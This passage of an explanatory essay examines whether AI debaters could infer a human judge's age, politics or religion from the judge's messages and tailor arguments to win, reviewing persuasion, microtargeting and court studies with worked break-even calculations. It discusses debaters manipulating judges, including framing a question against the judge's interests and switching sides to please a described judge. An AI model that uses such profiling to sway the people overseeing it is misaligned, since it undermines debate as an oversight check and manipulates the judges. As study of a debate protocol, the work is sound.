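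After most sessions, the researcher revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their guesses. DeepSeek used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, even though it was the least accurate. If organisers asked an AI debater to review its own assumptions, it might give a similarly thoughtful answer and still go on misreading judges.

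### Acting on a guess

A debater could tolerate many bad guesses if it knew which ones to ignore. Stated confidence was a good guide for guesses about politics. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o's most confident political guesses were far more accurate than its least confident ones.

With the exam answers, the models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether a match was correct. The correlation between confidence and correct matches was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek. It was negative for Gemini (−0.14), Grok (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27), so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

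GPT-4o appears in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the contrast. The difference in texts is a more likely reason. Lee and colleagues used tens of thousands of texts, and GPT-4o could be confident about those on abortion and doubtful about those on football. The exam study used the same three texts every time, so the strength of the evidence, which confidence should reflect, hardly varied. The researcher had also picked texts in which the obvious cue was misleading, so a model that relied on it would be most confident when it was most wrong. Confidence about age might predict accuracy much better on a large, ordinary sample of writers, but nobody has shown this.

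Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument tailored to a correct guess raises a debater's chance of winning by 4 percentage points, and one tailored to a wrong guess lowers it by 8. Tailoring then helps on average only if the guess is right more than two-thirds of the time. For politics, the debater could act on only its most confident guesses. If 80% of those were right, it would gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points on average. If only half of its least confident guesses were right, acting on them would lower its chance of winning by 2 points on average, so it could ignore them. It would then have no guess to act on for many judges, since GPT-4o's confidence was low for most of the Reddit texts.

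Now suppose the debater guesses age as DeepSeek did. Its stated confidence of 88% would suggest an average gain of about 2.6 points, but at its real accuracy of 23% it would lose about 5.2 points. A stricter confidence threshold wouldn't help, because DeepSeek's confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. With GPT-4o, it would have selected more of the wrong guesses. The loss would be smaller with judges whose writing suits their age, but the debater couldn't identify those judges from its confidence.

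## What a judge's questions and reactions reveal

A debate judge may write only a few sentences, and many of them will be questions. It is hard to infer a judge's views from questions, because people often ask about views they don't share. There is little research on what questions reveal in AI debates, but there is some on single questions sent to chatbots and a good deal on judges in court.

### Single questions to a chatbot

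Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested what models infer about an unknown person from a single question. They used 212 everyday questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and left out any that contained names, pronouns or cultural references. They told 18 models to guess the writer's gender, race, economic status and education, and whether the writer lived in a city or the countryside. For each trait, the models could choose one of two values (for race, Black or White) or answer that they couldn't tell.

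GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 almost always guessed the writer's traits, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. Some models were cautious only about certain traits. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, guessed the writer's education for over 95% of the questions but seldom guessed gender or race.

These figures measure how often the models guessed, not how often they were right. Panda and colleagues treated "can't tell" as the right answer to every question and had no record of any writer's traits, so they could not check the guesses. They had also told the models to guess, so a high rate partly reflects how well the models followed instructions.

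The models mostly guessed that the writer belonged to majority or better-off groups. They nearly always described the writer as White and urban, and usually as well educated and well off. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53. Such guesses can be reasonable. For example, most Americans live in urban areas, so "urban" will usually be right about an American, whatever the question.

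The guesses about gender did depend on the question. Models tended to answer "male" for technical subjects and "female" for caring, teaching or planning a trip. In one example, a model guessed that someone asking what to know before a cruise was a woman, because it associated women with planning ahead. If a debater reasoned this way about assisted dying, it might guess that a judge who asked how doctors calculate a dose was a man, and that one who asked who sits with the patient was a woman. Several models described their guesses as speculative or biased but still made them.

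Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that the guesses affected the models' answers. They compared a model's ordinary answer to each question with the answers it gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the one for the gender the model had guessed. For example, when GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", its ordinary answer was an average distance of 0.93 from the answer for a man and 0.96 from the answer for a woman. The subject of the question alone could produce this pattern, as with the salary recommendations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied.

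Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed nearly all of their guesses about gender and race, although some models still guessed education. Debate organisers could give debaters the same instruction. It would probably stop a debater from stating its guesses, but the debater might still use them, since the models Neplenbroek and colleagues tested avoided stereotypes in direct answers but still used them in stories.

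### Questions in court

Courts offer a better test, because researchers can compare what judges ask with how they later vote. In the United States Supreme Court, nine justices question each side's lawyer, usually for half an hour. The petitioner, who lost in a lower court, wants the justices to overturn the ruling, and the respondent defends it.

In *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (2010), Epstein, Landes and Posner counted the justices' questions in 2,952 cases from the Court's 1979 to 2007 terms. The justices asked each side about 56 questions on average, and tended to ask the losing side more. Petitioners won 62% of all cases, 71% of those in which they faced fewer questions than the respondent, and 53% of those in which they faced more. Counting the words in the questions instead gave similar results, 72% and 50%.

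Under the odds rule, facing more questions has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 against that side. This evidence is too weak to change the best guess. Even petitioners who faced more questions won slightly more often than they lost, so a forecaster who knew only which side had faced more should still have predicted a win for the petitioner every time. That would have been right in 62% of cases, while the figures imply that picking the side that faced fewer questions would have been right in about 59%.

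The size of the gap between the number of questions each side faced is more informative. Epstein and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the petitioner's chance of winning from these numbers, controlling for factors such as the subject of the case and whether the federal government was a party.

| Questions to the petitioner | Questions to the respondent | Petitioner's estimated chance of winning |
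|---|---|---|
| 56 | 56 | 63% |
| 81 | 56 | 52% |
| 125 | 56 | 33% |
| 56 | 28 | 49% |

A petitioner is a clear underdog only after a very lopsided hearing. Few petitioners face as many as 125 questions, which is about three standard deviations above the average. A debate judge who asks three or four questions in total can't produce a gap that large.

Question counts were also least informative in the closest cases. When the petitioner won 9–0, the justices had asked the petitioner 51 questions on average and the respondent 59, but when the petitioner won 5–4, they had asked each side an average of 57.5. This is partly because questions from justices on opposite sides cancel out, which doesn't happen with a single judge.

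The transcripts for the 2004 to 2007 terms identify who asked each question, so Epstein and colleagues could compare each justice's questions with that justice's votes. When Chief Justice Roberts voted for the respondent, he had asked the petitioner an average of 14.1 questions and the respondent 8.6. When he voted for the petitioner, he had asked the respondent 12.1 and the petitioner 10.2, a smaller gap.

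The cue was much stronger for some justices than for others. Five extra questions to the petitioner roughly halved the estimated odds that Justice Ginsburg would vote for that side, but lowered Justice Scalia's odds by only about a fifth. Justice Breyer asked respondents, on average, about three more questions per case than he asked petitioners, so a respondent's lawyer who faced three extra questions from him had little reason to worry. A debater meeting a judge for the first time would not know these habits.

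Justice Kennedy's questions did not predict his vote at all. He was the Court's swing voter, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that he saw merit in both sides more often than the other justices did. If the same is true of debate judges, their questions would reveal least about the undecided ones, whose votes a debater has the best chance of changing.

### Reasons for asking the losing side more

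Epstein and colleagues discuss several explanations for the pattern. A judge who gets a poor answer may ask a follow-up question, then another, and end up voting against that lawyer because the answers never improved. In that case the judge formed the view during the exchange, so the questions don't reveal an earlier leaning. A judge might also suspect from the written arguments that one side is weak and question it closely to test that suspicion. Justice Ginsburg suggested this explanation to the journalist Linda Greenhouse.

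The justices may instead have largely made up their minds and be using their questions to the lawyers to argue with one another. They have little time to deliberate in private, so a hostile question can be meant for a colleague who is still undecided. Epstein and colleagues conclude that justices ask questions both to test the case before them and to persuade colleagues.

Judges' questions in court are linked to their votes partly because judges use questions to persuade their colleagues. A judge who sits alone in an AI debate has no colleagues to persuade, so the link might be weaker there. It could also be stronger, because a lone judge who has a doubt can't leave the question to somebody else.

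All of these results concern votes in particular cases. A justice who questions one company's lawyer closely may vote for a different company in the next case, and neither hearing need reveal a lasting trait. One lasting trait, ideology, did predict votes. In cases where the Court was divided, the seven conservative justices were on average 52 percentage points more likely to vote for a petitioner appealing a liberal ruling than for one appealing a conservative ruling. For the four liberal justices, the gap was 41 points in the opposite direction. But observers already know the justices' ideologies from long public records and do not need to infer them from questions at a hearing.

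It might be possible to infer a justice's ideology from their questions over many hearings. Three of the four liberal justices on the Court in the 2004 to 2007 terms asked significantly fewer questions of liberal petitioners than of conservative ones, and three of the conservative justices questioned conservative parties less than liberal ones. Epstein and colleagues did not try to infer a justice's politics from these patterns.

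### Hostile words and raised voices

The tone of a question can also reveal which side a judge favors. Black and colleagues (2011) counted pleasant and unpleasant words in the justices' questions and found that a lawyer who faced more unpleasant words was less likely to win. Dietrich, Enos and Sen (2019), in *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court*, compared the justices' words with the pitch of their voices, which tends to rise when people are agitated, often without their noticing.

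The recordings covered 1,773 cases from 1982 to 2014 and included 502 hours of the justices speaking. Dietrich and colleagues measured how far each justice's vocal pitch was above or below their own average, then compared their pitch when questioning each side. When the pitch was the same for both sides, a justice had a 55% chance of voting for the petitioner. When it was one standard deviation higher for the petitioner, that chance fell by seven percentage points.

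Pitch alone correctly predicted 57.5% of the justices' votes and 66.6% of case outcomes. It predicted outcomes about as well as a well-known forecasting program that uses 95 variables, which was right 64.8% of the time. However, pitch was only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than always picking the petitioner.

Emotional words were worse predictors. Dietrich and colleagues tried three lists of positive and negative words, each compiled by different researchers. Predictions based on two of the lists beat the same rule by less than one percentage point, and those based on the third did about eight points worse than the rule. This is discouraging for debate, where a debater usually sees only text. But a current language model would be much better than a word list at noticing sarcasm or polite hostility, and in a debate held by voice, a debater could also hear the judge's pitch.

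Recent work with language models has mostly studied a different problem, such as how to simulate a judge's questions. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) built simulated justices so that lawyers could practise before a hearing. They gave models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o the facts of a case, the argument so far and the name of the justice due to speak next, and had them write that justice's next question. Some versions also received a description of the justice's legal philosophy and politics, or could look up past votes. The researchers tested the models on material from 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024.

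People often found the simulated questions realistic, and they covered most of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. But they were less varied than real questions, and the simulated justices could be too agreeable. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues had lawyers break courtroom etiquette, make political remarks the justice would dislike, or start arguing for the other side. A real justice would be expected to object, but the simulated ones sometimes didn't.

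This experiment predicts the questions a known judge is likely to ask, whereas a debater would need to infer what an unknown judge is like from their questions. A model that could accurately simulate many kinds of judge could in principle do this by comparing how likely each was to have asked a given question, then applying the odds rule. A model whose simulated judges all ask similar questions would do this badly. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of inference or try to predict votes.

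### What judges write in debates

The experiment by Michael and colleagues provides some of the best examples of what a debate judge writes. It limited judges to 750 characters a turn, or roughly 125 words. Debates between human debaters lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so even a judge who always used the full allowance would have written fewer than 500 words in a typical debate.

In one debate that Michael and colleagues print in full, about why a Russian spy in a science fiction story sold weapons to some Cubans, the judge wrote about 235 words. About 30 of those came with the final verdict, so the debaters had a little over 200 words from which to learn about the judge while they could still use what they learned. Claude identified Kelsey Piper from less text than that, but it was working from a draft she had written rather than from requests for quotations like the judge's.

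The judge's messages are very casual, with "rn" for "right now", "ev" for "evidence", and "tryna" for "trying to". A reader could guess that the judge was young and American and had some experience of competitive debating. That guess would be easy to make without the messages, because all 19 participants worked for New York University and 12 of them were undergraduates on its debate team. The messages reveal nothing obvious about the judge's politics, religion or moral outlook.

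A judge's questions and reactions do reveal a lot about the verdict, however. The judge put the probability of the correct answer at 50%, then 30%, then 60% and finally 99%. The judge also told one debater that if a certain conversation in the story was part of a plot to frame the Cubans, "then yeah you win", which was more useful than any inference about the judge's character could have been.

A different judge heard the same question argued by a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer. This judge complained of "a lack of evidence", asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other side, and repeatedly demanded quotations. The judge's stated probability was 50% through most of these complaints, and the final verdict was 60% in the adviser's favour. Someone who read only the judge's messages would probably have predicted a verdict against the adviser.

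Judges learned to ask questions like these on purpose. In feedback sessions, participants recommended confronting an adviser with the best story for the opposite answer, because the adviser would then try harder to disprove it. They also advised judges to hide their frustration. So when a practised judge asks a sceptical question, it may be a technique they use on everybody, and a judge who seems calm may still be irritated.

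A judge's opening probability would probably reveal more in a debate about a moral question than in one about an unfamiliar story. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their probabilities before anyone had spoken, and in 91% of debates these lay between 45% and 55%, because the judges had never read the stories. Many people already have a view on assisted dying, so debaters could learn from an opening probability which way a judge leaned before the first speech.

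Michael and colleagues expected that debaters might sometimes need to know a judge's values, because the right answer to an ambiguous question can depend on the situation and goals of the person asking. The debaters would then need a profile of the judge, or would have to infer the judge's values from cues in the messages or draw them out in conversation, as the chat companion in Staab and colleagues' experiment drew out where people lived. They warn that debaters could abuse this by persuading a judge to accept a framing of the question that goes against the judge's interests.

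Neither Michael and colleagues nor Carro, Rahman, Kenton and their colleagues tested whether debaters could infer a judge's traits from the judge's own words. Michael and colleagues came fairly close, since their feedback form asked everyone to guess who else had been in the debate. Comparing debaters' guesses with the real names would show whether they could recognise a judge from a few messages, although people who debate together every week have an advantage that an AI debater would lack.

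### Three messages in a debate on assisted dying

The same few words from a judge can bear very differently on the judge's values and on the verdict, as an invented debate shows. Debater A argues for letting doctors help, and debater B argues against. The judge can write to the debaters, who don't yet see any probabilities. For simplicity, suppose that half of all judges give sanctity a lot of weight, and that half lean towards A and half towards B. The likelihood ratios below are also invented, except for one taken from the Supreme Court.

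After the opening speeches, the judge writes, "Could you both tell me how many patients use these laws each year, and where your figures come from?"

This request reveals almost nothing about the judge's values. Any judge, religious or secular, on the left or the right, could want the figures. A model like those in the *DAIQ* experiment might still label the judge educated and urban, but it would probably say that about anyone. The message doesn't show a leaning either, because it asks both sides for the same thing. A suspicious debater could read it as a worry that the numbers are growing, which would favor B, or as a hunch that they are small, which would favor A. The simplest explanation is that the judge doesn't know the figures and wants them.

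The next message goes only to A: "You haven't mentioned the sanctity of life. Doesn't that count for something?"

Now a debater has some evidence about the judge's values. If judges who give sanctity a lot of weight are twice as likely as other judges to write this, the probability that this judge is one of them rises from 50% to 67%. But "the sanctity of life" is a stock phrase in this debate, and B may have used it a minute earlier. Many judges would then ask A to reply, whatever they believed. Those who give sanctity a lot of weight might be only 1.2 times as likely to do so, and the probability would rise only to 55%. The debater should check who introduced the phrase before drawing any conclusion about the judge.

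The question is also slight evidence of a leaning, since it challenges one side. If the Supreme Court's ratio of 1.5 applied here, the judge would be 60% likely to lean against A. That estimate is generous, because the ratio came from comparing more than a hundred questions per case and this is one question. A judge who supports assisted dying might ask the same question because she wants to hear A answer the strongest objection before she votes for A. Even a judge who holds life sacred may not want the law to enforce that belief.

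A describes the safeguards in its proposed law. The judge answers, "I'm not convinced. Two doctors sign a form, and who checks the doctors?"

This message is the strongest evidence so far of which way the judge leans. If judges who lean against A are three times as likely to react this way as those who lean towards A, the odds that she leans against A rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. But the message slightly weakens the case that she cares most about sanctity. Somebody who thinks it is always wrong to help a patient die has less reason to ask who checks the paperwork, because no amount of checking would make the law acceptable to them. If the likelihood ratio is 0.7, the probability that she gives sanctity a lot of weight falls from 67% to 58%. A debater that had decided after the question about sanctity that the judge was religious and opposed on principle would now become more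 confident of the verdict for the wrong reason.

The 82% is probably too high, because both of the judge's critical messages went to A and could have a single cause. Perhaps the judge always questions the side that wants to change the law because she thinks it has more to prove. If so, the debater has treated one habit as two pieces of evidence. The judge could also be testing A's argument, like the judge who kept complaining about the adviser's evidence and then sided with the adviser.

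If the rules let the debaters see the judge's probability for A, they don't need most of this guesswork. A fall from 50% to 35% after the message about safeguards would mean that the judge's doubt was real and had reduced her support for A. If the probability stayed at 50%, she was probably testing the argument or had not yet decided what to make of it. The debaters couldn't tell from either result whether she was religious.

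## What a correct reading is worth to a debater

A debater gains from reading its judge only if it infers a trait correctly, adapts its arguments to that trait, and wins a verdict it would otherwise have lost. In the debate on assisted dying, it might infer from the question about the sanctity of life that the judge is religious, and open its next speech with an argument from faith. That would achieve nothing if the judge had already made up her mind, or if she thought the law should not be based on religion.

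In most experiments on tailored persuasion, researchers ask people for their age, party and other traits in a survey, then give the answers to the persuader so it doesn't have to infer them. The results therefore show how much a correct reading helps. A debater that had to guess these traits would sometimes be wrong, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

### Shared beliefs and votes

Tailoring an argument to a trait can help a debater only if the trait affects how people judge arguments. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) tested this on 67,315 debates from Debate.org and 198,759 votes by people who had read them. Voters stated their own position before and after a debate and awarded points to the debaters, mainly for convincing arguments. Many voters' profiles also listed their religion, political ideology and views on issues such as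 abortion.

Durmus and Cardie trained simple classifiers to predict each voter's choice. Some used only what the voter had in common with each debater, and others used only the language of the debate, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone. They ran two kinds of test:

- **Religion.** The debaters had different religious views, for example an atheist and a Christian. The classifier had to predict which of them had won over a voter who changed position.
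- **Politics.** One debater was liberal and the other conservative. The classifier had to predict which of them got more points from a liberal or conservative voter, whether or not the voter had changed position.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The baseline always picks whichever side, for or against, won more often in the training data.

| Test | Debates | Baseline | Shared beliefs | Language | Both |
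|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | About religion | 56.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Religion | All topics | 57.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| Politics | About politics | 50.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Politics | All topics | 51.8 | 74.0 | 56.9 | 75.2 |

In debates about politics, shared beliefs predicted votes better than any program could from the text alone. A program that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for everyone who read a debate, and voters disagreed so often that even the best possible one would have been right only 75.4% of the time.

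However, the political test includes people who voted for the side they already supported, and a debater gains nothing by tailoring its arguments to them. Among voters who changed position in debates about religion, shared beliefs did no better than language. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some conservatives may have voted for a debater because the debater was also conservative. An AI debater has no party or faith to share with its judge, although it could try to sound as if it did.

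*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) also found that similarity between speaker and audience helps predict who wins. Most of the features that predicted whether a particular audience would respond to an argument were different from those that made arguments popular in general. Tailoring an argument to a judge may therefore be a partly separate skill from arguing well.

### GPT-4 with its opponent's survey answers

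The best-known evidence that tailoring works is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debate lasted about ten minutes, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

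The table shows how each type of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

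An 81.2% increase in the odds would turn a 50% chance into 64%. But this figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it combines the value of the data with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, enough to turn a 50% chance into 60%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. Salvi and colleagues reported this difference as statistically significant, then withdrew the claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected result suggests that the data helped, but doesn't establish it.

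The shifts in opinion were also modest. In the 2024 preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, which had 820 participants, people who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their data moved an average of 0.14 points towards its side.

GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had the data. If the data helped, it probably did so by guiding GPT-4's choice of arguments. Human opponents did no better with the data, perhaps because they had to read it and work out how to use it in the same few minutes.

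### Larger trials with small gains

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a cleaner test, because it compares tailored messages with generic ones by the same model. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some people read a message tailored to one to nine of their own traits, such as age, religion, party and occupation. Others read a message tailored to traits they didn't have, or a generic message. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message added to support for the position, compared with a group that read nothing.

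| Issue | Tailored to correct traits | Generic | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, tailoring to the correct traits did slightly worse than no tailoring, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Tailoring to the wrong traits did significantly worse than no tailoring. Using nine traits was no better than using one, and no single trait, including religion and party, was more useful than the others.

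Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best arguments on these issues may be much the same for everybody, or GPT-4 may not know what particular groups believe. Or it may know a group's typical view but write to a stereotype that puts off members who don't share it. A debater who correctly infers that a judge is Catholic could make the same mistake, for instance by quoting the bishops when the judge disagrees with them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they tested one model with one prompt, and that they expect other experiments to find some benefit from personalization.

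A much larger experiment did find one, but it was small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. In the simplest form of personalization, the model received the person's initial agreement with the position, from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it. This information is much closer to a judge's stated probability and comments than to a guess about the judge's religion. The other methods also used nine demographic and political facts, either to train the model or to help a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies.

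Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the effect came from arguments the model could have made without knowing anything about the person.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's moral values, made it less persuasive. This is discouraging for a debater hoping to exploit a judge's moral outlook, although the models did not always have information about their listener. The advantage of facts might also shrink in a debate, because an opponent could challenge false claims. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from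 78% to 62%.

### Differences in design

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 81.2% reported by Salvi and colleagues doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. Each of their 12 conditions had only 50 debates, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one in Britain.

If the difference is real, message length might explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose one argument, and knowing something about the person could help it choose. A 200-word message or a nine-minute conversation has room for several arguments, one of which may suit the reader anyway. None of these trials tested this explanation. If it is right, the word limits that stop debaters from winning by writing more would also make a correct reading of the judge more valuable.

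Two other explanations are less convincing. The choice of model can't explain the contrast between the two earlier experiments, since both used 2023 versions of GPT-4. Conversation alone can't explain it either, because the British participants had conversations too. But Salvi's participants had to argue for an assigned side, which can harden people's opinions, and a debate judge doesn't have to do this.

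Small shifts in opinion also matter less when the debater's reward depends only on who wins. A shift of 0.43 points changes the verdict only if the judge would otherwise finish within 0.43 points of the dividing line. If judges' final positions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 4 verdicts in 1,000 would change. If they were spread evenly from 40 to 60, about 20 in 1,000 would. Under rules like those of Michael and colleagues, which based the debater's score on the judge's final probability, even small shifts would change the debater's score.

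### Debaters that know their judge

The trials discussed so far had one persuader and no judge. Experiments with AI debate are more directly relevant, but none of them tests every step from a trait to a verdict.

In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models often switched sides to suit the judge described to them, for example a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. But Carro and colleagues told the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and never had it play the person described, so the experiment can't show whether switching won any verdicts. Switching may even have hurt the debaters, who were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held beforehand. About 85% of the time, the judge also gave the same verdict on a question whoever was debating, so tailoring could change few verdicts.

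A persuader who knows the judge's opinion can benefit greatly from choosing which side to argue. Rahman and colleagues ran sessions in which a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer to a question about COVID-19. Their results imply that human judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 86% of sessions where it defended the answer they already favoured, and in 60% where it opposed that answer. An adviser that could always argue for the judge's initial answer would therefore win 86% of the time, compared with 73% if it chose its side at random.

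A guess based on a trait would help much less. If the adviser could use the judge's apparent politics to pick the judge's preferred answer 55% of the time, it would win only about 74% of its sessions. Most debates also assign sides, so a debater could use what it knew about the judge only to choose its arguments.

Rahman and colleagues tested that situation with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges and told it to judge as that person would. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew this description and 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't. Revealing the judge's beliefs therefore showed no sign of making the verdicts less accurate.

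Tailoring may still have an effect. Both debaters knew the description, so their advantages may have cancelled out, and a result for accuracy doesn't show what one debater would gain if it alone could read the judge. The AI judges were also poor substitutes for people, agreeing with the human judges' verdicts on 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without any description.

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters, so the results show how much those beliefs matter when debaters don't tailor their arguments to them. They mattered a great deal for some AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right verdict in 93.4% of debates when the researchers instructed it to hold a true belief about the general topic, and in 8.1% when they instructed it to hold a false one. A debater that knew the belief could have predicted about 93% of the verdicts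 but would have had little chance of changing them.

Human judges were more open to persuasion. Those who were less confident before the debate seemed to improve about four percentage points more, although this could be chance. A debater might therefore gain more from knowing how firmly a judge holds a view than from knowing the judge's religion or party. Similarly, in court, a justice's ideology helps to predict their vote, but a lawyer can't change that ideology.

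### The break-even rule

A simple formula gives the accuracy at which the gains from right guesses outweigh the losses from wrong ones. Suppose that tailoring to a correct guess raises its chance of winning by g percentage points, compared with an untailored argument, and that tailoring to a wrong guess lowers it by l points. If the guess is right with probability p, then:

average gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

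The average gain is positive when p is greater than l / (g + l).

With invented values of 4 for g and 6 for l, the threshold is 6/10, or 60%. GPT-4o was right about 65% of the time when it guessed a person's party from one text. A debater with 65% accuracy gains 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 6 = 0.5 points, or one extra win in 200 debates. At 85% accuracy, which would probably take many texts or an unusually revealing one, the gain is 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 6 = 2.5 points, or one extra win in 40.

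The value of g depends on how many people with the trait respond as the debater expects. Suppose an argument from the sanctity of life gains 7 points with 70% of religious judges and loses 3 points with the other 30%, who think the law should be neutral. Then g is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4. If only half of religious judges respond well, g falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 6/8, or 75%. The debater would need to be surer that the judge is religious, because the judge's religion would be a weaker guide to her vote.

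The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts gives rough estimates of g and l, although it measured support for a policy rather than verdicts. Messages tailored to the wrong traits did 3.08 points worse than generic ones, which is the estimate of l. Correctly tailored messages also did worse, by 1.37 points, so the estimate of g is negative. If that were the true value of g, tailoring wouldn't help at any level of accuracy.

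If we instead use the 0.43-point gain from the British experiment, the threshold is 3.08/3.51, or 88%. This is only an illustration, because it combines two countries and two formats. It may also be too high, since every trait GPT-4 received in the wrong-trait condition was false, and a debater with one mistaken belief about its judge would probably lose less. If a wrong guess lowered the score by only 0.43 points, the threshold would fall to 50%, but a debater who guessed right 65% of the time would gain only 0.13 points on average.

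A debater can also limit its losses by hedging. It could put the argument about sanctity second, after one about safeguards that most judges would take seriously. This would lower l, but it would also lower g, because the argument that suits a religious judge would get less space.

### Tailoring in front of an opponent

In most of the persuasion trials, nobody was there to point out what the model was doing, but in a debate the opponent can. Suppose debater B decides that the judge is religious and answers her question about who checks the doctors with a speech on the sanctity of life. Debater A could reply, "You asked about oversight, and my opponent gave you a sermon." The judge would then notice that B had misjudged her and had not answered her question.

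Such replies increase the average loss from a wrong guess, l. If A exposes half of B's wrong guesses and B loses a further 6 points each time, l rises from 6 to 9. Exposure could also reduce the average gain from a correct guess, g, since a religious judge might resent an obvious appeal to her faith. If A exposes a quarter of B's correct guesses and B loses 8 points each time, g falls from 4 to 2. All of these numbers are invented.

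| What the opponent exposes | g | l | Accuracy needed | Average gain at 65% accuracy | Average gain at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 60% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Half of wrong guesses | 4 | 9 | 69% | −0.55 | +2.05 |
| Half of wrong guesses and a quarter of correct ones | 2 | 9 | 82% | −1.85 | +0.35 |

Once its opponent started exposing its mistakes, a debater with 65% accuracy would do better not to tailor its arguments. At 85%, tailoring would still help, but only barely in the last case.

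Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide its tailoring because research they cite found that people thought less of a message once they realised it was targeting them. However, that research was about single messages, and none of the debate experiments measured what happens when an opponent points out the tailoring.

Pointing out an opponent's tailoring to the judge would work best when the tailoring is crude, such as flattery or moralizing that ignores the question. A debater would find it much harder to object to an opponent that had five true arguments and led with the one most likely to persuade this judge. An honest debater also chooses its argument to suit the judge when it answers a worry the judge has just expressed. A dishonest opponent could then accuse it of pandering, and if such accusations often succeeded, honest debaters would learn to avoid the judge's real concerns.

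An equally able opponent can read the same messages and tailor its arguments too. The two debaters' efforts might largely cancel out on a factual question, but they might not on a moral one, because the judge's values can favor one side. If the judge in the debate on assisted dying gives great weight to sanctity, B has several arguments that would appeal to her and A has few. A correct reading would then help B more than A, even if A had the better case.
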